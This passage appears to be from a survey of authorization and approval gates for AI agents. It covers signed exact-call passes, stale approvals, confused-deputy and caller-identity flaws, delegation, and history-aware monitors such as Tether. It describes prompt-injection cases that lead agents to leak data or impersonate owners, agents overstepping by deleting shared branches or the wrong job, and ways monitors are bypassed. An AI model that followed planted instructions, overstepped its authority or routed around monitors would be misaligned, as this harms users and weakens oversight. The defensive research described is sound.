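Systems can also pass an exact-call approval to each other as a signed document. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes such a design. Wang works at Ond Holdings, and ZeroGate is part of the research behind OSuite, a platform for governing agents, so Wang has an interest in the design's success.

Wang's example is a report that a team finishes before its release time. The file, its destination and the account that will upload it are already known, so an approval service can review the upload in advance. If the service approves, it signs a pass that can be used only once and expires soon. The pass contains a fingerprint of the action, which is a short code computed from its details, including the contents of the file. If anyone changes the file or the destination, the fingerprint no longer matches. The pass also names the agent and session that may use it and records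 the policy version the service used to approve the action.

Just before the request is released, a program called the adapter computes a new fingerprint from it. The adapter must not copy the fingerprint from the pass, because the comparison would then always succeed. The gate compares the two fingerprints and checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the pass has been used. It then marks the pass as used and records its decision in one atomic step before letting the request go. In one test, eight processes tried to use the same pass at once, and exactly one succeeded.

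The action has to match the approved one exactly, even if the new action seems safer. A pass for a $40 refund doesn't permit a $30 refund, even though the policy might allow any refund up to $60. This keeps the gate's check simple, but an agent that changes a harmless detail needs a new approval.

The passes in Wang's tests expire after five minutes. If the facts behind an approval change once a day on average, as in the earlier example, about 0.35 percent of passes will go stale before they expire. At that rate, a 30-day permission will almost certainly go stale. A short expiry time limits the harm a stale approval can do, but it doesn't detect staleness. If the facts change after one minute, expiry alone leaves the pass usable for another four.

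To measure how approving in advance affects the time writes take, Wang ran 4,800 file writes on Microsoft's Azure cloud, all of which succeeded. Half obtained approval when a worker process was ready to carry out the write, and half already had a pass by then. The table gives the 95th-percentile time for the final step, from when a worker took up the write until the gate gave permission. It also gives the average time for the whole process, from the start of the approval to the confirmation that the file had arrived.

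| Writes handled at once | Final step, approved on demand | Final step, approved in advance | Whole process, approved on demand | Whole process, approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Approving in advance made the final step faster but the whole process much slower. The experiment approved 160 writes as a batch before starting any, so most passes waited for the rest of the batch. In one write that Wang follows in detail, waiting accounted for most of the 1,295 milliseconds. Advance approval therefore saves time only if it happens during a wait that would have occurred anyway, as with the finished report. An agent also can't submit its next call for approval until it knows what that call will be.

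Wang also states what a successful check guarantees. If the gate accepts a pass, a full review at that moment would have allowed the same action, provided that six conditions hold:

1. The approval service judged the action correctly, and nobody forged or altered the pass.
2. The check takes account of every fact on which the approval depends.
3. The adapter describes the real request and sends exactly that request.
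4. The facts behind the approval are still current when the gate checks the pass.
5. The gate's other checks, such as those on identity, expiry and budget, are correct.
6. The gate checks the pass and uses it up in one atomic step, and the record survives a crash.

The guarantee covers only actions the gate allows, so the gate may still refuse actions that a full review would allow. It also doesn't cover what happens after the check. If the program crashes right after the check, the pass is used up even though nothing has been written, and the only way to detect this is to compare the result with the approval.

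ZeroGate doesn't meet the fourth condition by itself. The gate compares the pass with a copy of the policy and state in its own database, and nothing in the design updates that copy automatically. If an administrator revokes the agent's access in another system, the pass still matches the copy, but both are out of date. ZeroGate can also fail to meet the sixth condition when two offices have separate databases. Each office could accept a copy of the same single-use pass, because neither would have a record of the other's use.

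### When the text matches but the facts have changed

Checking that an action matches the approved text keeps anyone from swapping in a different action, but the facts behind the approval can still change, as in the example of the rewritten script.

Wang tested several rules on 1,460 invented requests involving payments, emails, deployments and storage. The correct verdict was to refuse 1,360 and allow 100. A rule that only compared each action with the approved one wrongly allowed 1,200 of the 1,360. In these cases the action was unchanged but something else was wrong, such as a different agent using the approval or an exhausted budget. ZeroGate's full set of checks made no errors. A comparable set of rules that lacked only the checks on whether policies and other facts were current wrongly allowed 240 requests.

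Wang wrote the requests, the correct verdicts and the rules, so these counts depend on which cases he chose and don't estimate how often matching would fail in practice. They still show that many things can invalidate an approval even when the wording of the action stays the same.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from commercial insurance. A company's application to insure property worth $8.2 million breaks the insurer's guidelines in three ways. A senior underwriter, who decides which risks to accept, reviews the three exceptions and approves the policy. Before the AI agent issues it, an inspector reports a fourth exception.

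The agent's call to issue the policy hasn't changed, and a valid approval from the right person is on file, so a gate that compares the text and looks for an approval will let the call through. But the underwriter agreed to insure the property when it had three known problems, and nobody has decided whether to insure it now that four are known.

### A claim approved at $4,800

To prevent this, Bhadane and colleagues propose tying each approval to the facts it was based on. They distinguish between an approval, which records that a person or an authorised agent agreed to an action, and an allowance, which is the software's current permission to carry it out. The approval stays on file, but the allowance lasts only while the relevant facts stay the same.

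Suppose an agent may approve insurance payments below $5,000 without a senior reviewer, and it approves a claim at $4,800. A program called the controller checks the approval against the company's rules, the agent's authority and the evidence in the case. If the approval passes, the controller issues an allowance and records every input to its decision, including the $4,800 estimate, the $5,000 limit, the agent's authority, the required documents and the version of the policy that applied.

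Every later event in the case goes into a log that nobody can edit. If an event changes one of the recorded inputs, the allowance lapses and the controller decides again. Here, a revised estimate of $7,200 arrives before the payment goes out. The amount was a recorded input, so the old allowance lapses. Because the new amount is above the limit, the controller holds the payment and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. If the reviewer approves it, the controller checks all the current requirements again before issuing a new allowance.

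The pending call may still be "pay $4,800", which the agent approved and which is below the limit. A gate that checks only the call would let it through, so the gate also has to check the current estimate in the case file.

The same rules determine what other events would do to the allowance.

| Event before the payment | Does the allowance survive? | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant changes a phone number that played no part in the decision | Yes | Lets the payment go ahead |
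| The estimate rises to $4,900 | No | Decides again, and can allow the payment without a senior reviewer |
| The company lowers the limit to $4,500 | No | Decides again, and asks for a senior reviewer |
| The estimate rises to $7,200, then returns to $4,800 | No | Decides again, even though the original figure is back |

The strict result in the last row may be justified even though the facts are the same as at the start. The log now contains the reason for the change, and an estimate that has gone up and down may deserve another look. The rule is also simple to enforce, because the controller only has to check whether a recorded input has changed since the decision.

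Just before the payment, the program that holds the payment credentials checks with the controller that the allowance is still current. The controller must not accept any new event between this check and the payment request, or the time-of-check to time-of-use gap would reopen. Bhadane and colleagues prove that no covered action leaves the system without a current allowance. Their proof assumes that every such action goes through the controller, that relevant changes reach the log in time, that nobody alters the records, and that nothing comes between the last check and the request.

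Those assumptions leave some risks uncovered. If an assessor has revised the estimate but not yet entered the revision, the controller will allow the old payment. An employee who pays the claim through a different system bypasses the controller.

### Testing the state-bound allowance

Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 cases that they wrote themselves. Each case is a scripted series of events, with no live AI model. Something goes wrong in 27 of them, and the other 15 are free of problems. The researchers ran each case through their controller and through a simpler one that checks each action only once.

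In 15 cases, a later event invalidated an approval the system had already given. The state-bound controller identified all 15 and held 14 of the actions before they were sent. The remaining action was valid when sent, but the facts changed before the outside service finished it, so the controller had to compensate for the effect afterwards. The simpler controller let all 15 through. Both controllers caught eight other problems that were already present when the agent proposed the action.

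The 15-to-0 result is weak evidence of how the design compares with realistic alternatives, because the researchers built the simpler controller never to re-check. They acknowledge that a gate that applied the current rules just before each action could detect many of the same changes, but they did not test one. Two of the four authors, Bhadane and Gupta, give email addresses at runctrl.ai, which suggests a commercial interest in this kind of product.

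The state-bound design probably has its clearest advantage over a fresh check when an approval rests on human judgement. A fresh check of the $7,200 claim against the $5,000 limit would catch the problem without any record of the earlier decision. For the $8.2 million property, a fresh check might only confirm that a senior underwriter had approved the policy, which would still be true. The gate needs a record of what the underwriter considered to detect that the approval no longer applies.

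To catch stale approvals, the state-bound controller sent 14 of the 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the simpler controller. It also held one action unnecessarily when an amount changed but stayed within the same limit. Bhadane and colleagues did not measure how much work this would create in a real company. Repeated requests tire reviewers, so the narrower approvals may protect less than they appear to.

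The number of repeat requests depends on which facts the controller treats as relevant. The researchers also tried a version in which any change to the case cancels the allowance. They compared it with the version that checks only the recorded inputs, using five additional cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events and no stale approvals. Cancelling on any change led to 74 new decisions and five unnecessary cancellations, while checking only the recorded inputs led to neither.

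That result depends on the researchers having correctly listed the relevant facts in cases they wrote themselves. In a real company, someone has to work out which facts each decision depends on, including indirect ones such as a figure calculated from another figure. If the list is too long, the controller asks for approval again when nothing important has changed. If it leaves out a fact that matters, an outdated approval stays in force without warning. Bhadane and colleagues therefore advise treating more facts as relevant, or asking a person, when it is unclear what a decision depends on.

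## When the approver does not know who is asking

An approval can cover the exact call and reflect the current facts but still serve the wrong person. If a shared office assistant opens the salary file for a curious colleague who isn't allowed to see it, the assistant is a confused deputy, which is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a caller who lacks it.

### The compiler and the billing file

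Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains where the name comes from. About eleven years earlier, Hardy was working with the systems of Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file in that directory, and it could also write debugging output to a file the user named. The engineers let the compiler write to any file in SYSX so that it could save its statistics.

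The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. The compiler had a licence for SYSX, so the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the records.

Hardy explains why the obvious patches don't work. The compiler can't refuse every file name in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. Refusing only the billing file leaves other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the list of forbidden files whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers added the licence.

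The problem arose because the compiler had two sources of authority, the user's permissions and its own licence, and no way to specify which one applied to a request. Tymshare added a system call that let a program select between them. A request to open the billing file under the user's authority would then have failed. The fix didn't generalise easily, because some programs needed more than two authorities and files weren't the only things that needed protection. The Unix `access` call is a similar patch, but it leaves a gap between checking permission and using the file.

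Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a thing and gives its holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output instead of a file name. A user with no capability for the billing records could not supply one, so the compiler would not need to check the user's permissions. Unix file descriptors work in much the same way.

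Hardy had a stake in the idea because he worked for Key Logic, which developed a capability-based operating system. But later theory supports his distinction. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities are fundamentally different from conventional access control.

### One delete request from two people

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an agent as a confused deputy if it accesses a resource for a user when the agent is permitted to access that resource but the user is not.

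Suppose a design studio shares an assistant in its team chat. Priya owns the studio's storage account, and Tom is a guest who may only read files. The assistant logs in to the storage service with its own credential, which lets it delete anything. Priya and Tom each write "Delete the Harbour folder", and the assistant proposes `delete_folder("/projects/harbour")` both times.

| What the gate uses | Priya asks | Tom asks | Tom asks and adds "I'm Priya" |
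|---|---|---|---|
| The call alone, with a rule that allows deletions | Allowed | Allowed wrongly | Allowed wrongly |
| The call alone, with a rule that forbids deletions | Denied wrongly | Denied | Denied |
| The call and a name the model fills in | Allowed if the model gets the name right | Denied if the model gets the name right | Possibly allowed |
| The call and the name from the chat login | Allowed | Denied | Denied |

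The gate needs to get the caller's identity from somewhere other than the model, because Tom can influence any name the model writes into the call. The storage service can't correct the gate's mistake, since it receives a valid credential from the assistant whoever is asking. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* warns that if the user's identity isn't passed along with the call, every call runs with the agent's permissions.

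For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing live agents that had email, chat accounts, files and a command line. The paper describes eleven cases, including some where agents obeyed people who weren't their owners or believed people who lied about who they were. The study was exploratory, so it doesn't show how often agents make these mistakes.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists three ways agents differ from Hardy's compiler. A model's choices depend on its prompt and can vary from run to run. The authority behind a call can pass through several people, agents and services. And the harmful request may arrive inside an email or document, so it may not come from a user. These differences probably make capabilities harder to use well. The compiler's code fixed which capability went with which output, but a model that holds several capabilities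 chooses among them after reading text that anyone might have written.

### Servers that remember a login

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents and holds the credentials for the services those tools use. When an agent calls a tool, the server uses its own credentials, so a database or email service can identify the server but not the agent or the person it is acting for.

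*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains how the caller's identity gets lost. A conventional web application can pass the user's identity along with every request. An agent's requests come from a language model, often run by another company, and developers can't rely on the model to remember and forward that identity. Many developers therefore have the user log in to the server once. The server stores the resulting authorization and relies on it for later calls instead of checking each one. Huang and colleagues compare three patterns.

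| Pattern | What the server checks | What happens when a second caller arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No authorization | Nothing | The call runs |
| Authorization once, then stored | Whether anyone has logged in | The call runs under the first caller's login |
| Authorization for each caller | Whether this caller has logged in | The second caller has to log in |

The researchers call the flaw caller identity confusion. They attribute it to the developers of individual servers rather than to the protocol, which allows a server to reuse a login but doesn't specify whose calls the login should cover.

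To find out how common the flaw is, the researchers collected 6,137 publicly available servers written in Python or JavaScript. Their analysis program finds where a tool call begins to run, follows the code to sensitive operations such as writing files, and looks for a check on the current caller along the way. When the effect of a server's authorization code was unclear, they ran the server on their own machines and observed whether a call succeeded under an existing login. They found 2,846 insecure servers, or 46.4 percent.

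That percentage may be slightly low, because the study lists 2,554 servers as secure and doesn't explain why another 737 are in neither group. Among the servers with a verdict, 53 percent were insecure. The share was 65 percent among those with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, so popularity was no safeguard. In a sample of 100 projects, the analysis also missed 8 to 10 percent of the authorization cases it should have detected.

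The figure also includes faults other than confusing one caller with another. Of the insecure servers, 1,279 had no authorization checks, which is a simpler fault. A server on one person's laptop that only that person's agent can reach has no second caller to confuse. Huang and colleagues examined published code, not live installations, so they measured how often developers leave out the check, not how many servers a stranger could use.

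The fix is to bind each login to its caller. When a client connects, the server opens a separate session that records the login, the caller's identity and the connection, and it checks every later call against that session. Running the server in a restricted environment limits the damage but doesn't help it tell callers apart.

In the researchers' sample code, "caller" means the client program. The studio's assistant is a single client no matter who is typing, so a server fixed this way would still treat Tom and Priya as the same caller unless the assistant opened a separate session for each of them.

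### When one agent instructs another

An agent can also fail to pass on what the user authorized when it delegates to another agent. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks a main agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a payment request. The main agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without saying that the user authorized only reading. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays.

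According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models are particularly prone to approving actions without knowing who is asking, because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

An approver that watches a sub-agent can also mistake the main agent's instructions for the user's. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in auto mode, whose classifier compares each call with the user's messages. When the main agent starts a sub-agent, the main agent's instruction appears in the sub-agent's record as a user message, so the task looks fully authorized.

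In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. Suppose the main agent had told a sub-agent, "Delete the old branches on the server." A classifier that saw only the sub-agent's record would find an explicit request and a command that carried it out.

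For this reason, Anthropic runs the classifier at the moment of delegation, while the user's own words are still available and the instruction is still recognisable as the main agent's choice. The classifier can block the delegation, and if it doesn't, it reviews the calls the sub-agent makes. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier checks its full history in case something the sub-agent read while working hijacked it. If the classifier finds a problem, the results are kept but carry a warning, which can't undo what the sub-agent has already done.

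The check at delegation covers only the instruction. "Fix the failing build" may be a fair reading of the user's request, but it leaves the sub-agent to decide how to fix it. Anthropic doesn't report separate error rates for the handoff checks, so it is hard to know how much they help.

Another approach is to send proof of the user's authority along with the work. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that every handoff carry authority that software can trace cryptographically to a grant from a human. In the invoice example, the finance sub-agent would receive a grant only to read invoices, so the payment service could refuse to pay. Such a grant must also be revocable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that withdrawing a permission must interrupt agents already at work, and that sub-agents may keep running after someone stops their supervisor.

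### Signing every message

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, presents a gateway that ties each tool call to a person. It would handle Priya's request as follows:

1. Priya's software signs her message with her secret key. The signature covers her user ID, the session, a fingerprint of the message, the time and a random number that works only once.
2. The gateway verifies the signature and rejects a message if its timestamp is more than five minutes off or its number has already appeared. Priya's first verified message reserves the session for her.
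3. The agent must attach the ID of the latest verified message to every tool call, and the gateway uses it to look up who is asking.
4. The gateway checks whether Priya's role (owner, member, guest or system) permits the tool, whether the arguments are within set limits, and whether she has made too many calls.

The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so a manipulated agent can't rewrite the rules. If Tom writes "I'm Priya", the message still has his signature, so the gateway applies the rules for guests.

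Kodathala tested the rules on nine attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments blocked four. The other five attacks used tools that the owner legitimately needs, so a rule that ignored the caller had to either allow or block them for everyone. This result follows more from the earlier argument about identical requests than from the quality of the software. Kodathala wrote the arguments-only version himself to imitate a rival system, and didn't run the rival's own code.

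In a second test, 15 models faced eight attack scenarios. The 14 models that completed all eight each refused between 38 and 100 percent of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded. Kodathala acknowledges that this result was guaranteed, because the policy denied the dangerous tools to anyone but the owner. The benefit is that safety against these attacks no longer depends on which model a company uses.

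The gateway can control only the calls that reach it. In tests with two agent programs that still had their built-in tools, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. An operator has to disable such tools, cut off other routes out of the agent's machine, or keep the necessary passwords on the gateway.

Signatures also don't help when a harmful instruction enters the right person's session. Tom could write "delete the Harbour folder" in a shared document and wait for Priya to ask the assistant to work through it. The resulting call would carry Priya's verified identity. In Kodathala's test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the planted instructions also ran under the user's own identity. The gateway blocked all seven harmful calls the models made, but only because it limited the calls' arguments, mainly with a list of known payees. The same list blocked a legitimate payment to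 a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100 to 80 percent.

### A standard way to ask for permission

A company with dozens of gates may want them all to apply the same policy. AuthZEN, a project of the international standards body OpenID Foundation, defines a common format for the requests these gates send. The foundation's members adopted the standard in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (OpenID Foundation, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026).

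*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) separates the program that enforces a decision from the service that makes it. The enforcing program, here the approval gate, sends the service a request with up to four parts.

| Part | Meaning | Required? | For Tom's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The person or machine whose permission is in question | Yes | Tom |
| Action | What the subject wants to do | Yes | Delete |
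| Resource | What the action affects | Yes | The Harbour folder |
| Context | Circumstances such as time or location | No | 4:20 p.m., through the studio's assistant |

The decision service returns true or false, and may add reasons. A gate that uses the standard can't leave the caller blank, but it can name the wrong one. The standard allows the subject to be a machine, so a gate that always entered the assistant as the subject would comply and still treat Priya and Tom alike. The standard requires the decision service to trust what the gate sends. It doesn't specify how to write the policies or how the decision service should keep track of state.

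In *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (2026), a draft extension for MCP, Tulshibagwale and Olivier take the user's identity from the signed access token that accompanies a call. They make the user the subject and put the agent's identity in the context, so a policy can consider both. In a later post, *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (2026), they add that decisions about agents also involve the relationship between the user and the agent. For example, Priya may trust one assistant with her files and another only with her calendar.

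The draft has two weaknesses. An AuthZEN check takes place only if a program between the agent and the tool reads the instructions for building the request. Some of the context can also come from the agent itself. In the draft's main example, the request includes the number of the customer case the agent is working on. The gate copies this number from the arguments of the tool call, so a misled agent could supply the wrong one.

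### A known caller and the wrong action

Reliable identity would solve only part of the problem. If every call carried the user's verified name, each service could apply the permissions it already has for that user, as it does when people use it directly. This would stop Tom from deleting the folder through the assistant.

But people usually have permission to do far more than they want done in any one task. In another incident from Anthropic's log, a user wrote "cancel my job" about a program on a shared computing cluster. The agent looked through the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user's identity was not in doubt, and if the user had permission to delete that job, a check of identity and permissions would have allowed the deletion even if it was the wrong job. *Delegation Without Trust* describes this problem in hijacked agents, which are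 authorized to act but are used in a way that was not intended.

Take the earlier example of 100 identical requests, 4 of them harmful. Suppose guests sent only 3 of the requests, all harmful, and the fourth harmful request came from an owner's session after the agent read a planted instruction. An approver that knows who the callers are can deny the guests' 3 requests and allow the other 97. This is much better than allowing or denying all 100, but it still allows the fourth harmful request, which looks identical to the 96 harmless ones.

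*DelegateGuard* (2026) ties an agent's authority to a purpose. Its capabilities control where a sub-agent may send data, whether the sub-agent may widen its authority or pass it on, and whether that authority continues after someone revokes it. A sub-agent assigned to summarise invoices could then lack the authority to pay them, even if its user may make payments.

*DelegateGuard* also proves that such limits can't prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can observe if the system ignores what the agent sends and how much. For example, an agent that has to email a client needs permission to do so, and that permission is the same whether the message contains a meeting time or another client's contract. *DelegateGuard* therefore calls for combining capabilities with content checks and rules about which data may be released.

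## When the approver does not know what happened before

The sales email was a leak only because the agent had queried customer records first. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives a similar example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. One supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them and copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

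The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. An approver who sees only this call has no reason to refuse it, because the same call would be correct if the file contained totals. The researchers call this a cumulative violation. An approver can recognise it only by relating the call to earlier events or to the data behind a file. A local violation, by contrast, is visible in the call itself, as when an agent tries to send a file to a prohibited recipient.

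### Rules that depend on the past

Security rules that depend on history are older than AI agents. Under the Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash formulated in 1989, the files a consultant may open depend on what the consultant has already read. The policy keeps consultants from advising a company after they have seen a competitor's confidential data. A consultant who has seen no bank's files may open those of any bank. After opening one bank's files, the consultant may not open another bank's but may still open an oil company's.

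Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a violation. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite step and no later step can undo it. Such rules are called safety properties.

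One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states: "no file read", where the program may do anything, and "file read", where the monitor blocks any attempt to send. The first read moves it from one to the other. The user's ban on sending raw invoice rows is also a safety property, because the violation occurs when the file is sent. But no such monitor can enforce a rule that everyone must eventually get access to some resource, because access could always come later. Setting a maximum waiting time makes that rule enforceable.

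Schneider also found that these monitors can't enforce the rule "no secret may leak" exactly. A message reveals a secret if it would have been different had the secret been different, and a single run doesn't show that. Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, which also stops harmless messages.

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, asked what a monitor loses if it stores only the set of events that have occurred, without their order. The set is enough for the Chinese Wall policy, which depends only on which files a consultant has opened. It isn't enough for a rule that someone must review a report after the agent's last edit and before the agent sends it. The set is the same whether the review came before or after the edit, but the agent should be allowed to send the report only if the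 review came after.

Fong's proof uses four events and a rule that permits them in only two orders, *abcd* and *badc*. After the first two events of either order, the monitor has stored the same set, {*a*, *b*}. It must then allow *c* to permit the first order and *d* to permit the second, so it also accepts *abdc*, which the rule forbids.

He then showed more generally that whenever a monitor stops distinguishing between some histories, there is at least one rule it can no longer enforce. The weakest monitor in the resulting hierarchy has no memory, so it always gives the same verdict on the same call. An approval gate that judges each call separately is a monitor of this kind. Among monitors with partial memory, one that stores only which functions are currently running can enforce some rules that one storing a set of past events can't, and vice versa.

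### Showing the history to reviewers

People can apply rules about past events if the approval screen shows them the relevant ones. The invoice example comes from a study that tested four screens on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Twenty volunteers used each screen, and each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, for 960 decisions in total.

The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments of the call. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of all earlier events. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the result of the action. In the invoice case, a statement just above the buttons read "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and added that the call would send it to the auditor. Reviewers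 could open the events that supported the statement, but they still had to judge for themselves whether the action broke the user's rule.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
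| Arguments, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

(The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and higher scores mean more demanding work.)

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Between the first screen and the third, the number of harmful requests that reviewers approved fell from 66 of 120 to 39. Reorganising the facts reduced it further, to 29, but this further drop could be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between scenarios and people, the researchers estimate the drop at 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They describe their analysis as exploratory and didn't register it in advance.

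The ledger seemed to save about five seconds per decision compared with the log, although the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. It didn't help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The extra facts also made reviewers more likely to block legitimate requests. This matters more outside the laboratory, where harmful requests are rarer. Suppose 4 of 100 requests are harmful, as in the earlier example, and reviewers make errors at the same rates as in the study. With the short description, they would make about 2.2 false allows and 8 false blocks. With the ledger, they would make about 1 false allow and 13.6 false blocks, and take roughly twice as long. Real error rates would probably differ, since people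 who almost never see a violation tend to stop looking for one.

### Tracing a file to its sources

The ledger's statement about the attachment comes from lineage tracking, in which software records the provenance of each file, meaning where its data came from. The tracker doesn't rely on the agent's account of its work. It records the calls the agent actually makes and what they do, and it updates each file's list of sources accordingly. If the agent writes a file *z* after reading inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the sources of *z* include all the sources of those inputs:

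S(*z*) ⊇ S(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ S(*x*ₖ)

Suppose the agent copies rows from `invoices.csv` into `rows.csv`, then combines `rows.csv` with a cover note to make `report.csv`. The source of `rows.csv` is `invoices.csv`, and the sources of `report.csv` are `invoices.csv` and the note. Copying or renaming `report.csv` doesn't change its sources, so the gate can still connect the final email to the invoices.

This rule causes false blocks because it counts every input as a source, even if none of its contents reach the output. If an agent reads the invoices to check a date and then writes an unrelated letter, the rule counts the invoices as a source of the letter. A ban on sending anything with that source would block even the summary totals, because the agent has to calculate them from the raw rows. The gate therefore also needs a way to determine which kinds of processing make the data acceptable to send.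 The ledger's monitor does this by comparing how the agent produced the file with the user's instruction to send "summary totals only".

To test the monitor without human reviewers, the researchers wrote 36 pairs of tasks, each with a harmful and a harmless version. They used 12 pairs during development and kept 24 for the test. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, acted as the agents. When every request went through, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 harmful runs. When the monitor could block requests, the agents did so in 6 and 7. Each agent also completed 4 fewer of the 120 harmless runs.

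The researchers then removed parts of the monitor to find out which ones mattered. They measured detection on 80 scripted cumulative violations and counted the forbidden actions that Llama still carried out.

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected | False alerts | Forbidden actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 | 5 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| No links between files and their sources | 48 of 80 | 6 of 120 | 18 of 120 |
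| No accumulated record of earlier events | 16 of 80 | 3 of 120 | 31 of 120 |
| No comparison with the user's instructions | 30 of 80 | 15 of 120 | 27 of 120 |

Detection fell from 86 to 20 percent without the accumulated record, so the monitor relied on that record and wasn't just reacting to suspicious-looking calls. Without the user's instructions, it missed more violations and raised three times as many false alerts. The researchers scripted the 80 violations as five variants of each of 16 tasks, which limits their variety.

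The monitor also depends on a complete record of what the tools do. When the researchers withheld part of that record, it detected 51 of the 80 violations. It blocked any request whose history was incomplete, so it still let through only 8 forbidden actions, but the share of harmless tasks that agents completed dropped to 77 percent.

### Tracking files through shell commands

Lineage is harder to track when an agent uses a command line, because a command such as `python3 build.py` doesn't list the files it will read. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and watches its system calls. The monitor makes the changes permanent if the rules permit what the command did, and discards them otherwise.

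In their main example, an agent may read a confidential inventory and may upload a status report to GitHub, but must not upload the inventory. The agent takes three steps:

1. It uploads `report.txt`, which is public, and the monitor allows this.
2. It copies the inventory over `report.txt`. The monitor allows this too, but changes the label on `report.txt` from "public" to "sensitive".
3. It runs exactly the same upload command as in the first step, and the monitor blocks it.

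Tether keeps a label like this for every file and network address. It also keeps one for the agent's working memory, and raises it whenever the agent reads something more sensitive. Anything the agent writes afterwards gets at least that label. Copying a file doesn't affect the agent's label, because the contents don't pass through the model.

System calls don't show what a program does with data internally, so the monitor assumes that a program that reads one file and then writes another has transferred data between them. A command that searches the whole disk for a word opens every file on it, including the secret ones. The monitor then treats the agent as having read those secrets and restricts what the agent can do next.

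Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. The monitor stopped all 344 attacks and blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent. Seventeen of those blocks came from commands that only opened sensitive files. In most of the others, the agent had edited a protected file although its task didn't call for it, and Sistla and colleagues consider those blocks correct.

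For comparison, auto mode in Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5, stopped 91.6 percent of the attacks and blocked 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. When given Tether's rules in writing, it stopped slightly fewer attacks, 89.2 percent, but blocked only 3.5 percent of the harmless runs.

The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether could follow every action, which excludes background processes and database queries. It also leaves out attacks that involve no forbidden flow of data, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. The researchers also developed the rules using the same benchmarks. A language model proposed a set of rules, the researchers tried it on benchmark runs, and they repeated this until the rules no longer blocked too many harmless runs. On unfamiliar tasks, the share of harmless runs blocked would therefore probably be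 higher than 4.7 percent. Even at 4.7 percent, if one run in a thousand were an attack, the monitor would block about 46 harmless runs for every attack it stopped.

### Remembering a whole session

Some monitors store a summary of the session instead of following every file. One is *Nexus*, a safety monitor by Hossain and colleagues (unrelated to the system of the same name for cloud servers and personal devices). Across an agent's turns, it keeps a record of which sensitive items the agent has accessed, which permissions it has used, how many unsafe attempts it has made, and how much it has spent in total.

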